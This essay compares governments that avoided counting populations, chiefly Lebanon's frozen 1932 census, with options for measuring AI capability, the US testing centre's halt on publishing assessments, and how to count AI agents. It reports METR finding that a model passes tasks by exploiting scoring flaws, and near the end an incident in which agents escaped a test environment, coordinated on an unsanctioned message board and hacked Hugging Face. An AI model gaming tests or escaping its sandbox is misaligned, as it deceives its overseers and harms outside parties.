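# Declining to measure AI capability, numbers or economic share to preserve human arrangements

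## How governments have kept shares of power fixed by not counting people

Governments sometimes decline to measure something because the result would create pressure to change who gets what. Lebanon is the best-known example. Its politicians divide parliamentary seats and high offices among religious communities, and no Lebanese government has ever held a census that might show how badly the division fits the population. A state worried about machines outgrowing people could in principle do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). It could decline to publish official figures on how capable AI systems are, how many are running, or how much of the economy's output they produce, in the hope of preserving institutions built around human work and authority. Nobody appears to have proposed this policy for AI. The case for it, and much of the case against it, rests on an analogy with countries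 that have tried something similar with people.

### What a census decides

A census counts everyone in a territory and usually records a few facts about each person, such as age, address and sometimes religion or ethnicity. Officials use the results to plan schools and share out tax revenue, and in some countries to allot seats in parliament or civil service jobs. Where a group's share of seats depends on its share of the population, a new count can change how power is divided, and every group can work out beforehand whether it would gain.

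Suppose that group A makes up 55% of the population and group B 45% when a rule divides the 100 seats in parliament between them in proportion. Forty years later, B has grown faster and the proportions have reversed. If officials hold a census and apply it, A loses ten seats and its majority. Without a census, A's leaders can keep calling the old division the lawful one, so A finds reasons to delay the count and B asks for it. These numbers are close to Lebanon's in 1975. Cooley (2020), in *Consociationalism and the politics of the census in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, borrows the phrase "refusal to count" from David Kertzer and Dominique Arel to describe this behaviour. Kertzer and Arel attribute it to a group's fear that the figures will show it is a minority and cost it power. Prestige is also at stake, because the largest group can claim the state as its own.

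An *official measurement* is a figure that a public authority produces or adopts and that institutions act on. An *unofficial estimate* is a figure from researchers, companies or rival groups that no authority has adopted. It may be more accurate than the official measurement and still change nothing. A *frozen share* is a division of seats, offices, money or legal power that stays the same while the quantities behind it change. A's 55 seats become a frozen share as soon as B starts to catch up. A share can stay frozen even when everyone in the country knows roughly how the numbers have moved, as long as no new official measurement replaces the old one or nobody applies the new one.

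### Lebanon

France, which ruled Lebanon under a League of Nations mandate, held the country's only census in 1932. Its total depends on who counts as Lebanese. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009) gives a population of 793,246, with six Christians for every five Muslims. Country Studies, a reference series, gives 861,399, which includes Lebanese living abroad. Monthly Magazine's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives 1,046,146 registered Lebanese, of whom 793,396 lived in the country.

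The emigrants mattered politically because many were Maronites, members of the Catholic church that was then the country's largest sect. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* reports a belief among academics that the census may have overcounted them on purpose. It also quotes a 1999 study of the census by Rania Maktabi, a professor at Østfold University College, who finds a Muslim majority on Lebanese territory from the creation of the modern state and "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". If she is right, the share of power that Lebanon froze did not match its population even when it was set.

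When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders divided power through an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslim ones, making it about 55 percent Christian. According to Makdisi and Sadaka (2005), in *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975–90*, the president chaired the cabinet and appointed the prime minister, and in practice his powers also gave Maronites an edge in appointments to senior administrative posts. The constitution promised each community equitable representation in public jobs for a temporary period, without defining "equitable" or setting an end date.

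Lebanon has held no population census since 1932. According to Country Studies, governments deliberately avoided one because Christian communities, especially the Maronites, feared that the number of Muslims would lead to the loss of their privileges. Lebanon did hold a census of buildings, dwellings and establishments in 2004, and *The Population of Lebanon* notes that surveys in 2007 and 2009 let the state's statistics office estimate how residents were spread across the governorates. The 1932 registers are also still in daily use. According to Maktabi, applicants for Lebanese citizenship must prove that their family line appears in them, and voters must vote in the district where the census registered their family, which for some means hours of travel.

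Lebanon has many unofficial population estimates. A Beirut company, Statistics Lebanon, claims to have counted every citizen village by village. Its founder, Rabih Haber, told *The Nation* that he would not share the data but that it would not surprise the average citizen. Another firm, Information International, used population figures from 1932 and 2006 and voter numbers from 2018. *Annahar* (2019) reported its finding that the Shia had grown by 946 percent and the Orthodox Christians by 147 percent. In 2016 voter lists appeared on an Interior Ministry website, presumably by accident, and *The Economist* calculated from them that Shia made up 29 percent of voters, Sunnis 28 percent and Maronites 21 percent. No one is required to reallocate seats because of these estimates. Marc Farra, a programmer who helped turn voter lists into a public map of the electorate, doubted that his project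 mattered much, since people already knew that the real numbers differed from the government's.

By the mid-1970s, on the estimate Makdisi and Sadaka use, Christians made up about 45 percent of Lebanon's population and Muslims about 55 percent, but Christians held the majority of parliamentary seats. Muslim leaders repeatedly called for a more equal division. The Maronite establishment tended to ignore them, fearing the consequences of even a small loss of constitutional power. On 13 April 1975 a gun battle near a church in a Beirut suburb left four people dead, and that afternoon gunmen killed 27 passengers on a bus carrying members of Palestinian organisations. The war that followed lasted until October 1990 and by some estimates killed more than 144,000 people, about 5 percent of the population.

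Writers on the war mostly blame the division of power itself and treat the missing census as secondary. The 1990 *Primer* from MERIP, a Middle East research group, lists among the war's basic issues a 6-to-5 ratio that the National Pact froze on the strength of a "questionable" census, and a Christian elite that resisted challenges although Muslims had long been the majority. Makdisi and Sadaka also hold that Muslims had come to see the formula as unjust. A census every ten years would have given politicians a regular occasion to argue about the ratio, and without one, the side that gained from it never had to reopen the question. This is an inference, and it is hard to test because Muslims needed no census to feel aggrieved.

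Other factors also pushed Lebanon towards war. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) moved its armed struggle against Israel to southern Lebanon after Jordan expelled it in 1970, and allied with Lebanese parties that wanted reform. Syria and Israel later sent in armies. Makdisi and Sadaka cite research finding that civil wars lasted nine years on average with outside intervention and a year and a half without it. They also applied a standard statistical model of civil war by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, which relies heavily on economic variables. The model put Lebanon's risk in 1970 at 2.6 percent, compared with an average of about 6 percent for the countries in the data. Makdisi and Sadaka conclude that the main causes were political.

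Traboulsi's *From Social Crisis to Civil War (1968–1975)* puts more weight on class and region. Annual income per head was about $803 in Beirut and $151 in the south. Christians owned roughly three quarters of commercial firms, while Muslims, particularly Shia, made up three quarters of the industrial workforce. Poverty and sect overlapped so closely that a fairer seat ratio might not have settled the dispute. Lebanese accounts still disagree about the causes of the war. Syriac Press' *Lebanon 50 years after the war stopped it still hasn't truly ended* (2025) describes Muslim and leftist narratives that stress the inequalities of the sectarian order and Christian ones that stress Palestinian and Syrian interference. It concludes that the truth lies in how the two interacted.

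Lebanese deputies meeting in the Saudi town of Taif in October 1989 agreed, without a census, to split parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and to move powers from the Maronite president to the Sunni prime minister. War and negotiation ended the old fixed ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones, but the new fixed ratio followed the population no more closely. On the 2016 voter lists, Shia and Sunnis alone made up 57 percent, so Christians held half the seats with at most 43 percent of the voters.

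### Counts left vague, kept back or disputed

Many states leave ethnicity or religion out of their censuses for reasons unrelated to dividing power. *Social Statistics and Ethnic Diversity* (Simon, Piché and Gagnon, 2015) summarises a survey of 138 countries by the sociologist Ann Morning, in which 37 percent did not ask about ethnicity in the 2000 census round, generally in the name of national unity. France is the usual example. Where no law divides power by group, leaving the question out does not fix any group's share. Countries that do divide power by group can hold a census and still avoid a clear figure.

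Kenya counts its people every ten years and asks each of them "What tribe are you?", but it has never had a stable list of answers. *To count or not to count* (Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley, 2022) traces the list from 47 tribes in 1948 to 40 in 1962, and through later changes that officials have rarely explained. Many Kenyans say the country has 42 tribes, or a few more, but few know that the number 42 comes from the 1969 census. In 1979, the year after Daniel arap Moi became president, officials grouped several peoples together as Kalenjin, who numbered 966,548. Moi's own people, the Tugen, had numbered 130,249 in 1969.

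Kenya published ethnic totals for the nation and for each district until 1989. It published none in 1999 and only national totals in 2009 and 2019. Scholars of the Kenyan census call the result "cultivated vagueness" and argue that it suits citizens as well as the state, because large groups can go on expecting their numbers to win elections, small groups can hope for a place on the census list, and nobody has to settle who belongs to which group. But Kenya has no equivalent of Lebanon's 6-to-5 rule. Its large groups compete for the presidency by building alliances, so the vagueness protects expectations and reputations more than any fixed entitlement.

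An agency can also collect figures without publishing them. *The Choice of (Selective) Ignorance* (Zanger-Tishler, 2022) compares the yearbooks of Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics for 1948 to 1964 with the bureau's less widely circulated reports and raw census data, and finds ethnic breakdowns that the bureau had but did not publish. The Israeli state therefore had information that the public lacked, whereas in Lebanon, voter lists and private surveys leave the government little better informed than anyone else.

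Various quotas in Bosnia and Herzegovina rested on the census of 1991, taken before the killing and expulsions of the 1992–1995 war. The Dayton agreement, which ended the war, named Bosniaks (most of whom are Muslim), Serbs and Croats as the three "constituent peoples". It left most power with two self-governing halves, the Serb-majority Republika Srpska and the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live. In the government of Republika Srpska, for example, Serbs headed eight of the 16 ministries, Bosniaks five and Croats three, although Serbs made up about four fifths of the people there. When the country later took a new census, it ended up with two sets of results.

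Cooley recounts that the main Serb party wanted a census as early as 2005 to confirm the Serb majority in its half of Bosnia. Croat parties feared that a census would expose the Croats' decline, and Bosniak parties feared that it would confirm how many Bosniaks the war had driven out. The parties blocked one another until 2012, when parliament passed a census law, which the European Union had made a condition of closer ties.

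*Postmortem on a Stillborn Census* (Hayden 2020) describes how campaigners, most prominently Bosniak ones, encouraged emigrants to register as if they had never left. The law counted only people who usually lived in the country, but any adult could fill in the form for absent relatives. The questions about workplace and school would have helped to catch such answers, and international monitors at first recommended using them, then dropped the idea in favour of a simpler test. A rule based on the first seven questions left the residence of 207,005 people (5.67 percent) unclear, and adding workplace and school raised that number to 271,837. Republika Srpska's statisticians insisted on the stricter rule, but in May 2016 the director of the state agency imposed the simpler one. The agency published the results in June, hours before the legal deadline and nearly three years after the count.

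The parliament of Republika Srpska then passed a law ordering its own institute to process the data again. Republika Srpska now has two official results, because its law recognises only the institute's and the Federation recognises only the state agency's. The agency's figures for Republika Srpska are 14 percent higher than the institute's for Bosniaks, 11 percent higher for Croats and 3 percent higher for Serbs. The gaps are wider in towns that the armies had fought over, such as Prijedor, where the agency counted 23 percent more Bosniaks. Hayden thinks neither result is reliable on the number of residents. The agency could no longer publish a demographic report for the whole country, and the European Union, which had spent €13 million on the census, also paid for a household survey to collect some of the data the census was meant to provide.

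Some quotas changed despite the dispute. In December 2018 the election commission ruled that seats in the upper house of the Federation's parliament should follow the 2013 census figures. The main Bosniak party had wanted to keep using the 1991 figures until refugees had returned.

### Which power-sharing rules make a census a contest

Cooley compared Bosnia with Northern Ireland to find out why one census became a fight and the other passed almost unnoticed. Both places have what political scientists call consociational constitutions, which guarantee each major group in a divided society a part in government. A *corporate* constitution names the groups in advance and gives them fixed places, as Bosnia's does with its three peoples, while a *liberal* one leaves it to elections to show which groups matter and how much. Northern Ireland's arrangement, under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998,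 is mostly liberal. Parties win ministries according to their seats in the Assembly, and no law reserves seats for Protestants or Catholics.

The study covered each census from its preparation through the count to the arguments over the results, using official documents, news coverage and interviews with 31 people. In Bosnia, the quotas drove the dispute at every stage. During the count, Bosniak campaigners urged people to declare themselves Bosniak, Muslim and speakers of Bosnian, because anyone who wrote "Bosnian" under ethnicity was not counted among the three peoples and so lacked their rights. Civic activists told people to answer as they pleased, and some hoped that a large "other" category would strengthen the case for a new constitution.

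In Northern Ireland, politicians largely left the census questionnaire to the statisticians. Nationalists had boycotted the censuses of 1971 and 1981, but nobody ran a campaign like those in Bosnia over the 2001 or 2011 census. A bigger Catholic total would not have given any party an extra seat.

The Good Friday Agreement obliges the British minister for Northern Ireland to call a referendum on Irish unity if a majority for it seems likely, and politicians have long read the census figures on religion as a forecast of that vote. The 2011 census put people of Catholic background at 45.1 percent and those of Protestant or other Christian background at 48.4 percent. Mitchel McLaughlin of Sinn Féin wanted the census to ask directly which state people preferred, but the registrar general replied that censuses tend to record facts and avoid attitudes. So even under a liberal power-sharing design,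 the argument centered on the referendum, the one rule under which a majority would change the outcome.

Two cases are weak evidence, and these two differ in more than their quotas. The war had uprooted much of Bosnia's population, and 22 years had passed since its last census. "Bosniak" was appearing on the form for the first time, whereas people in Ireland had answered much the same religion question since 1861. Bosnia also needed three statistical offices to agree, and Northern Ireland only one. Cooley acknowledges most of this and concludes that vetoes give politicians the means to obstruct a census and corporate quotas give them a motive. He was explaining fights over counting and did not examine whether a quota lasts longer when nobody counts.

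### Open counts that left the seats alone

Two large democracies have kept shares of power fixed while publishing figures that showed those shares were out of date. The United States took its 1920 census on schedule, and it was the first to show most Americans living in towns and cities. The Constitution bases each state's seats in the House of Representatives on the census taken every ten years. But Congress passed no reapportionment law until 1929, largely because members from states that stood to lose seats resisted every bill. The House kept the distribution based on the 1910 census until the election of 1932, the first held under the 1929 law, which made reapportionment close to automatic.

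In 1976 India amended its constitution to fix each state's number of seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, according to the 1971 census, so that states that had lowered their birth rates would not lose influence as a result. A later amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. India still took censuses in 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011 and published the results, so anyone could calculate that slow-growing southern states held more seats than their populations warranted and fast-growing northern states held fewer. The Lok Sabha elected in 2024 still followed the 1971 shares. In June 2025 the government set 1 March 2027 as the reference date for the next census, which would be the first after 2026.

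The United States and India kept shares of power fixed while still counting their people. In the United States, Congress deadlocked over reallocating seats. India used a constitutional rule with a stated purpose and an expiry date. In both countries, the groups that lost out could calculate how much they were losing. Those in India also knew when they could reopen the question, unlike Lebanon's Muslims before 1975.

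### How long the freezes have lasted

Lebanon's 6-to-5 ratio lasted 46 years, from 1943 to 1989, through an armed conflict in 1958 and more than 14 years of later war. The equal shares that replaced it have lasted 37 years, also without a census. India's freeze reached its fiftieth year in 2026, the American one lasted about a decade, and Cooley found Bosnian institutions still using 1991 figures well over 20 years after the war. Frozen shares can last for decades, but it is much less clear that silence about the numbers preserves them, since India's freeze has outlasted Lebanon's 6-to-5 ratio even though its population figures are public. The comparison is limited because India was dividing seats among the states of a federation, and no Indian state kept a militia.

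Defenders of Lebanon's decision not to hold a census point out that Syria's civil war did not set off a full-blown sectarian conflict in Lebanon. Haber told The Nation that if seats followed the true numbers, "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". Maktabi calls what the country has "exclusionary stability" and thinks the fear of a census is overblown. Neither can prove their case, because nobody can observe a Lebanon that held a census in 1950 and then shifted a seat or two at a time between religious groups. That Lebanon might have avoided the civil war that began in 1975, or the census might have triggered a war sooner. Theories of bargaining give a reason to expect trouble either way, since a growing group cannot credibly promise to stop asking for more.

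Comparing countries that count with countries that do not is also difficult because governments are most likely to refuse a census where they already fear violence. Refusal would therefore tend to accompany conflict even if it did no harm. The broadest comparison to hand is about a related question, whether a census asks about ethnicity. Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley cite work by Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh, who gathered 1,333 census questionnaires from 156 countries and found that ethnic counting, rather than its absence, is associated with the onset of ethnic conflict. Lieberman and Singh warn against building policy on that finding, because the same counts may help governments redress severe inequalities between groups.

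## Testing AI capability in public, in secret or not at all

AI capability, unlike population, has no ready-made unit. Testers measure what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and recording the results. Any capability figure therefore depends on the choice of tasks, test conditions and scoring rule, and two honest testers can get different numbers for the same system.

### Two ways of measuring

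METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's staff collect tasks, mostly from software work, and establish how long skilled people take on each one. They then have the model try the tasks repeatedly and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a curve of the chance of success against task length and finds the length where that chance is 50%.

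Suppose a model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It will succeed on a third of eight-hour tasks, two thirds of two-hour tasks and four fifths of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish a four-hour task in minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

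The other common measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that many models attempt so that people can compare the results. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built from 41 security flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to build an attack on it. Its score depends on how far it gets through a series of milestones, from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, scored 24%.

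Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from partial progress. It reached the top of the ladder on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. The testers also ran a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the chain in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company.

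The testers switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the American models refuse such requests. An outsider with only the public versions would have measured the models' refusals along with their ability.

### Where the measurements are already failing

METR's current tasks are too easy to measure the best models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it calls values above 16 hours unreliable, and it could only place an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks of about that difficulty, and it has too few of them when a model passes nearly everything. Longer tasks would help, but finding out how long skilled people need for each one can take days of expert work. The estimates also depend on METR's mathematical modelling, and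 a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Cheating causes a much larger error. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. If a law applied to every model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how cheating was scored.

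Benchmarks also become less useful once they circulate widely, because developers train on enormous amounts of text and a good score may only show that the model has learned the test. Testers can therefore have a good reason to keep questions secret while publishing scores. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, gives this reason for withholding the data behind DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the American testing centre. Scale did publish the overall results. About 30 leading models were right roughly half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

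A government that would rather not have a capability figure may not need to refuse one, because the existing figures are becoming less precise. It is still clear that capability is rising, though not by how much. Even the lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol is about three times METR's January figure for GPT-5.

### How the American testing centre stopped publishing

The closest a government has come to declining to report AI capability was in the United States in 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it. CAISI tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI.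 By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models meet it. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

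A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The Hindustan Times also ran the story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally. The White House had also told it to take down its announcement of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a White House spokeswoman responded only with general remarks about agencies working closely together.

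According to the Journal's sources, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluating models, at a time when Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could carry out cyberattacks. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies also wanted more control over the process, and resented him for it. Other White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models. The Journal did not report that anyone wanted to protect human authority, jobs or institutions from AI. The American case shows what happens when officials withhold capability figures, but it is not a precedent for withholding them to preserve human arrangements.

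The halt was also less complete than the reports suggest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, a month after the Journal's story. CAISI found the Chinese model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in cyber capability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Both reports cover Chinese models, and Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of such models where appropriate. Officials may therefore have meant the halt mainly for American models, but nobody has confirmed this.

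Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a larger role for the NSA, and argued that open findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why CAISI could not publish its assessments. His main complaint was that, according to news reports he cited, CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. He also asked about CAISI's leadership, because the administration had removed one director after four days in April and the next had resigned in July.

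The new testing process stayed secret too. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter of 3 August from five senators asking for an unclassified account of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. By then the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, but had not told the public what was in it or when companies would start to use it. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still asking. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that led to a September agreement between the administration and the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

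By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

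Later that month it published draft guidance, not an assessment of any model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives a person beyond what they already know, and invites comments until 22 February. Cairncross was also leaving. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* links his departure to technology outages and a reset of cybersecurity priorities. It is not known whether his successor will let the centre publish its assessments again.

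### Who knows what under each policy

People who talk about "not measuring" AI can mean at least three different policies, and each leaves different people informed.

A government can decline to test at all. Developers will still test, because they need the results to improve and sell their models. Officials then depend on what companies choose to tell them, and the public depends on company advertising and outside research. In Lebanon, the lack of a census left every community guessing about the population. An AI developer, however, has detailed results on its own models, so a government that refuses to test will know less than the developer in any negotiation between them.

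A government can test models and withhold the results from the public, as American agencies have done with at least some models. Developers and security officials then know roughly the same things, since the executive order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but citizens see only the decisions. The five senators wrote after the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 following talks with officials. Outsiders could not tell what part any test result had played. The senators called the process "black-box" and warned that companies might adopt Chinese models to avoid sudden interruptions.

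One argument for this secrecy is that detailed results could point attackers to the most useful model, and another is that developers could train their systems on a published test. But Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the benchmarking process is classified while the NSA director has the final say on which models cross the threshold. Jake Taylor, who established the testing centre and now runs Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that safety benchmarks for powerful systems should be public and interpretable, because the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities.

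A government can also publish results without attaching a threshold to them. The published Kimi K3 assessment reports that the model finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, but that number creates no duty for Moonshot AI or anyone else. India similarly published its censuses while keeping each state's seats fixed. Rules that impose duties above a certain capability need a figure that some authority has adopted, so a government can stop them from taking effect by not adopting one, without hiding anything. The executive order does almost the reverse, because it provides for a threshold but classifies the tests behind it.

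These policies carry different risks for a government that wants to keep human institutions as they are. If it publishes test results without setting a threshold, citizens can argue that a rule is out of date. If it tests in secret, officials stay informed but citizens can't make that argument. If it refuses to test, both officials and citizens depend on the companies for information.

### Who goes on publishing

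An official halt in one country does not stop testers elsewhere from sharing results. In July 2026 AISI shared results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. It tests such models on narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks, and it planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3. No government can hide the capability of a downloadable model for long, since anyone with enough computing power can run it. The capabilities of closed models are easier to hide, because outside testers need the developer's help to try a version without safeguards.

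METR still publishes time horizons, with the warnings described above. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, a score of 167, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4. Journalists, investors and legislators use these estimates, but a government that dislikes them can dismiss them as unofficial.

### The case for governments measuring AI themselves

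The argument that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI predates current systems. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time so that officials can see change. Governments already do both with inflation and road traffic. Whittlestone and Clark complained that, for AI, officials relied on occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow.

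Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that the performance of commercial systems varied by gender and skin type, and IBM updated its system in response. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such occasional audits into a continuous stream of data. They accepted that contractors could do some of the work but thought governments should set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, because officials would then get answers to their own questions and develop the skills to interpret them.

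Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that, without government monitoring, companies would exploit the gap to release harmful systems, new releases would surprise policymakers into hurried lawmaking, and private interests would fund measurement that suited them. The American record only partly fits the second prediction. Mythos did upset the administration's hands-off approach, but by then the government had a testing centre with access to unreleased models. This went further than Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, under which governments would examine what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to company information. The centre did not prevent the surprise, although it may have reduced it. Clark worked at Anthropic when the paper appeared, and developers with good test results gain from official testing, so companies that call for more of it may be acting partly in their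 own interest.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a more urgent reason to keep governments informed. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development if they one day decide to. Some steps are almost impossible to reverse. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone, because the leading downloadable models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training already produces many copies. There is also no clear warning before restraint becomes impossible. Governments therefore need information before such a model exists. Otherwise, a developer could train and release one before officials knew about it.

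At a minimum, Barnett wants laws that require developers to report AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles to governments and that protect employees who blow the whistle. Further options include outside audits and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Rival governments could also exchange information about internal capabilities, which would help each judge how close the other was to a dangerous system.

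Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that nobody knows how to translate a score into a level of risk. Compulsory reports could therefore give officials plenty of numbers but no clear idea of when to act. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for better signals. His case for tracking chips is stronger than his case for tracking capability, because inspectors can locate and count chips. His argument also depends on governments wanting to keep the option of restraint. Executive Order 14409 gives the United States some of the information Barnett asks for through a voluntary framework and classified benchmarks, but only as long as developers choose to take part.

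## Counting AI systems and deciding what counts as one

Before a government can count AI systems, or refuse to, somebody has to decide what counts as one, because an AI system has no body and can run in thousands of places at once. A person has a single body, is in one place at a time and lasts from birth to death, so a census of people mainly needs a rule about residence and a reference date. Bosnia's statisticians could not agree on whether 207,005 of the people on their census forms lived in the country, but they never had to ask whether each was one person.

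Developers store a trained *model* as a file of numbers. To use it, they load the file onto chips and can run as many copies as the chips allow. An *instance* is one running copy. A *session* is one continuous job or conversation with a user. An *agent* is a system that carries out a task by taking steps of its own, such as searching files or sending messages, and many agents can start *sub-agents* to handle parts of the work.

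Suppose a company runs a single model, and at noon 10,000 customers each have a session open. In every session, the main agent has started four sub-agents to look things up. The company can truthfully report one model, 10,000 sessions or 50,000 agents. If an engineer then changes a setting so that every main agent starts nine sub-agents, the number of agents doubles to 100,000. The numbers of models and sessions stay the same, and the customers may notice no difference.

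Hardware doesn't settle how many AI systems there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one group of chips that acts as a hundred different virtual friends. An engineer might call that one instance, while the hundred users would each say they had a friend of their own.

Copying, pausing and merging also make agents harder to count. A user can duplicate an agent that has worked on a project for a week. The copies start out identical and then diverge, so a counter has to decide when one agent became two. A paused agent uses no computing power and exists only as a saved record, which the user may reopen tomorrow or never. Including paused agents would add every abandoned chat to the count, while excluding them could make it drop sharply every night while customers sleep. Agents can also merge, for instance when one takes over the notes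 of two others and continues with both sets of memories.

Some agents are also extremely short-lived. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an identification system intended to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that exist for 20 years. A computer running 20-millisecond agents one after another would run 4.32 million a day. A census taken at a single moment would record at most one of them, whereas an annual total would count each the same as an agent that ran all year.

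Most of these difficulties disappear when an AI system has a body. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* describes Chinese specifications that require every humanoid robot to have a 29-character identity code. The first 12 characters give the country, company and product model. Robots that run the same AI model would still each have their own code.

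Software can still be counted, but the counter has to choose a unit, and that choice can settle the result. An official could count models to get a low figure, or every sub-agent that started during the year to get an alarming one. Kenya's officials did something similar in 1979 when they grouped several small peoples together as one large community, the Kalenjin.

### The estimates that exist

No government appears to have published a count of running AI agents, so the available figures are unofficial estimates. The most reliable cover one company's systems at one time. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700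 had carried out the attack. The agents were parallel instances of models that OpenAI was testing, so a count by model would have shown only a few attackers.

Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in September 2026. This figure excludes the company's other platforms and everything its customers run.

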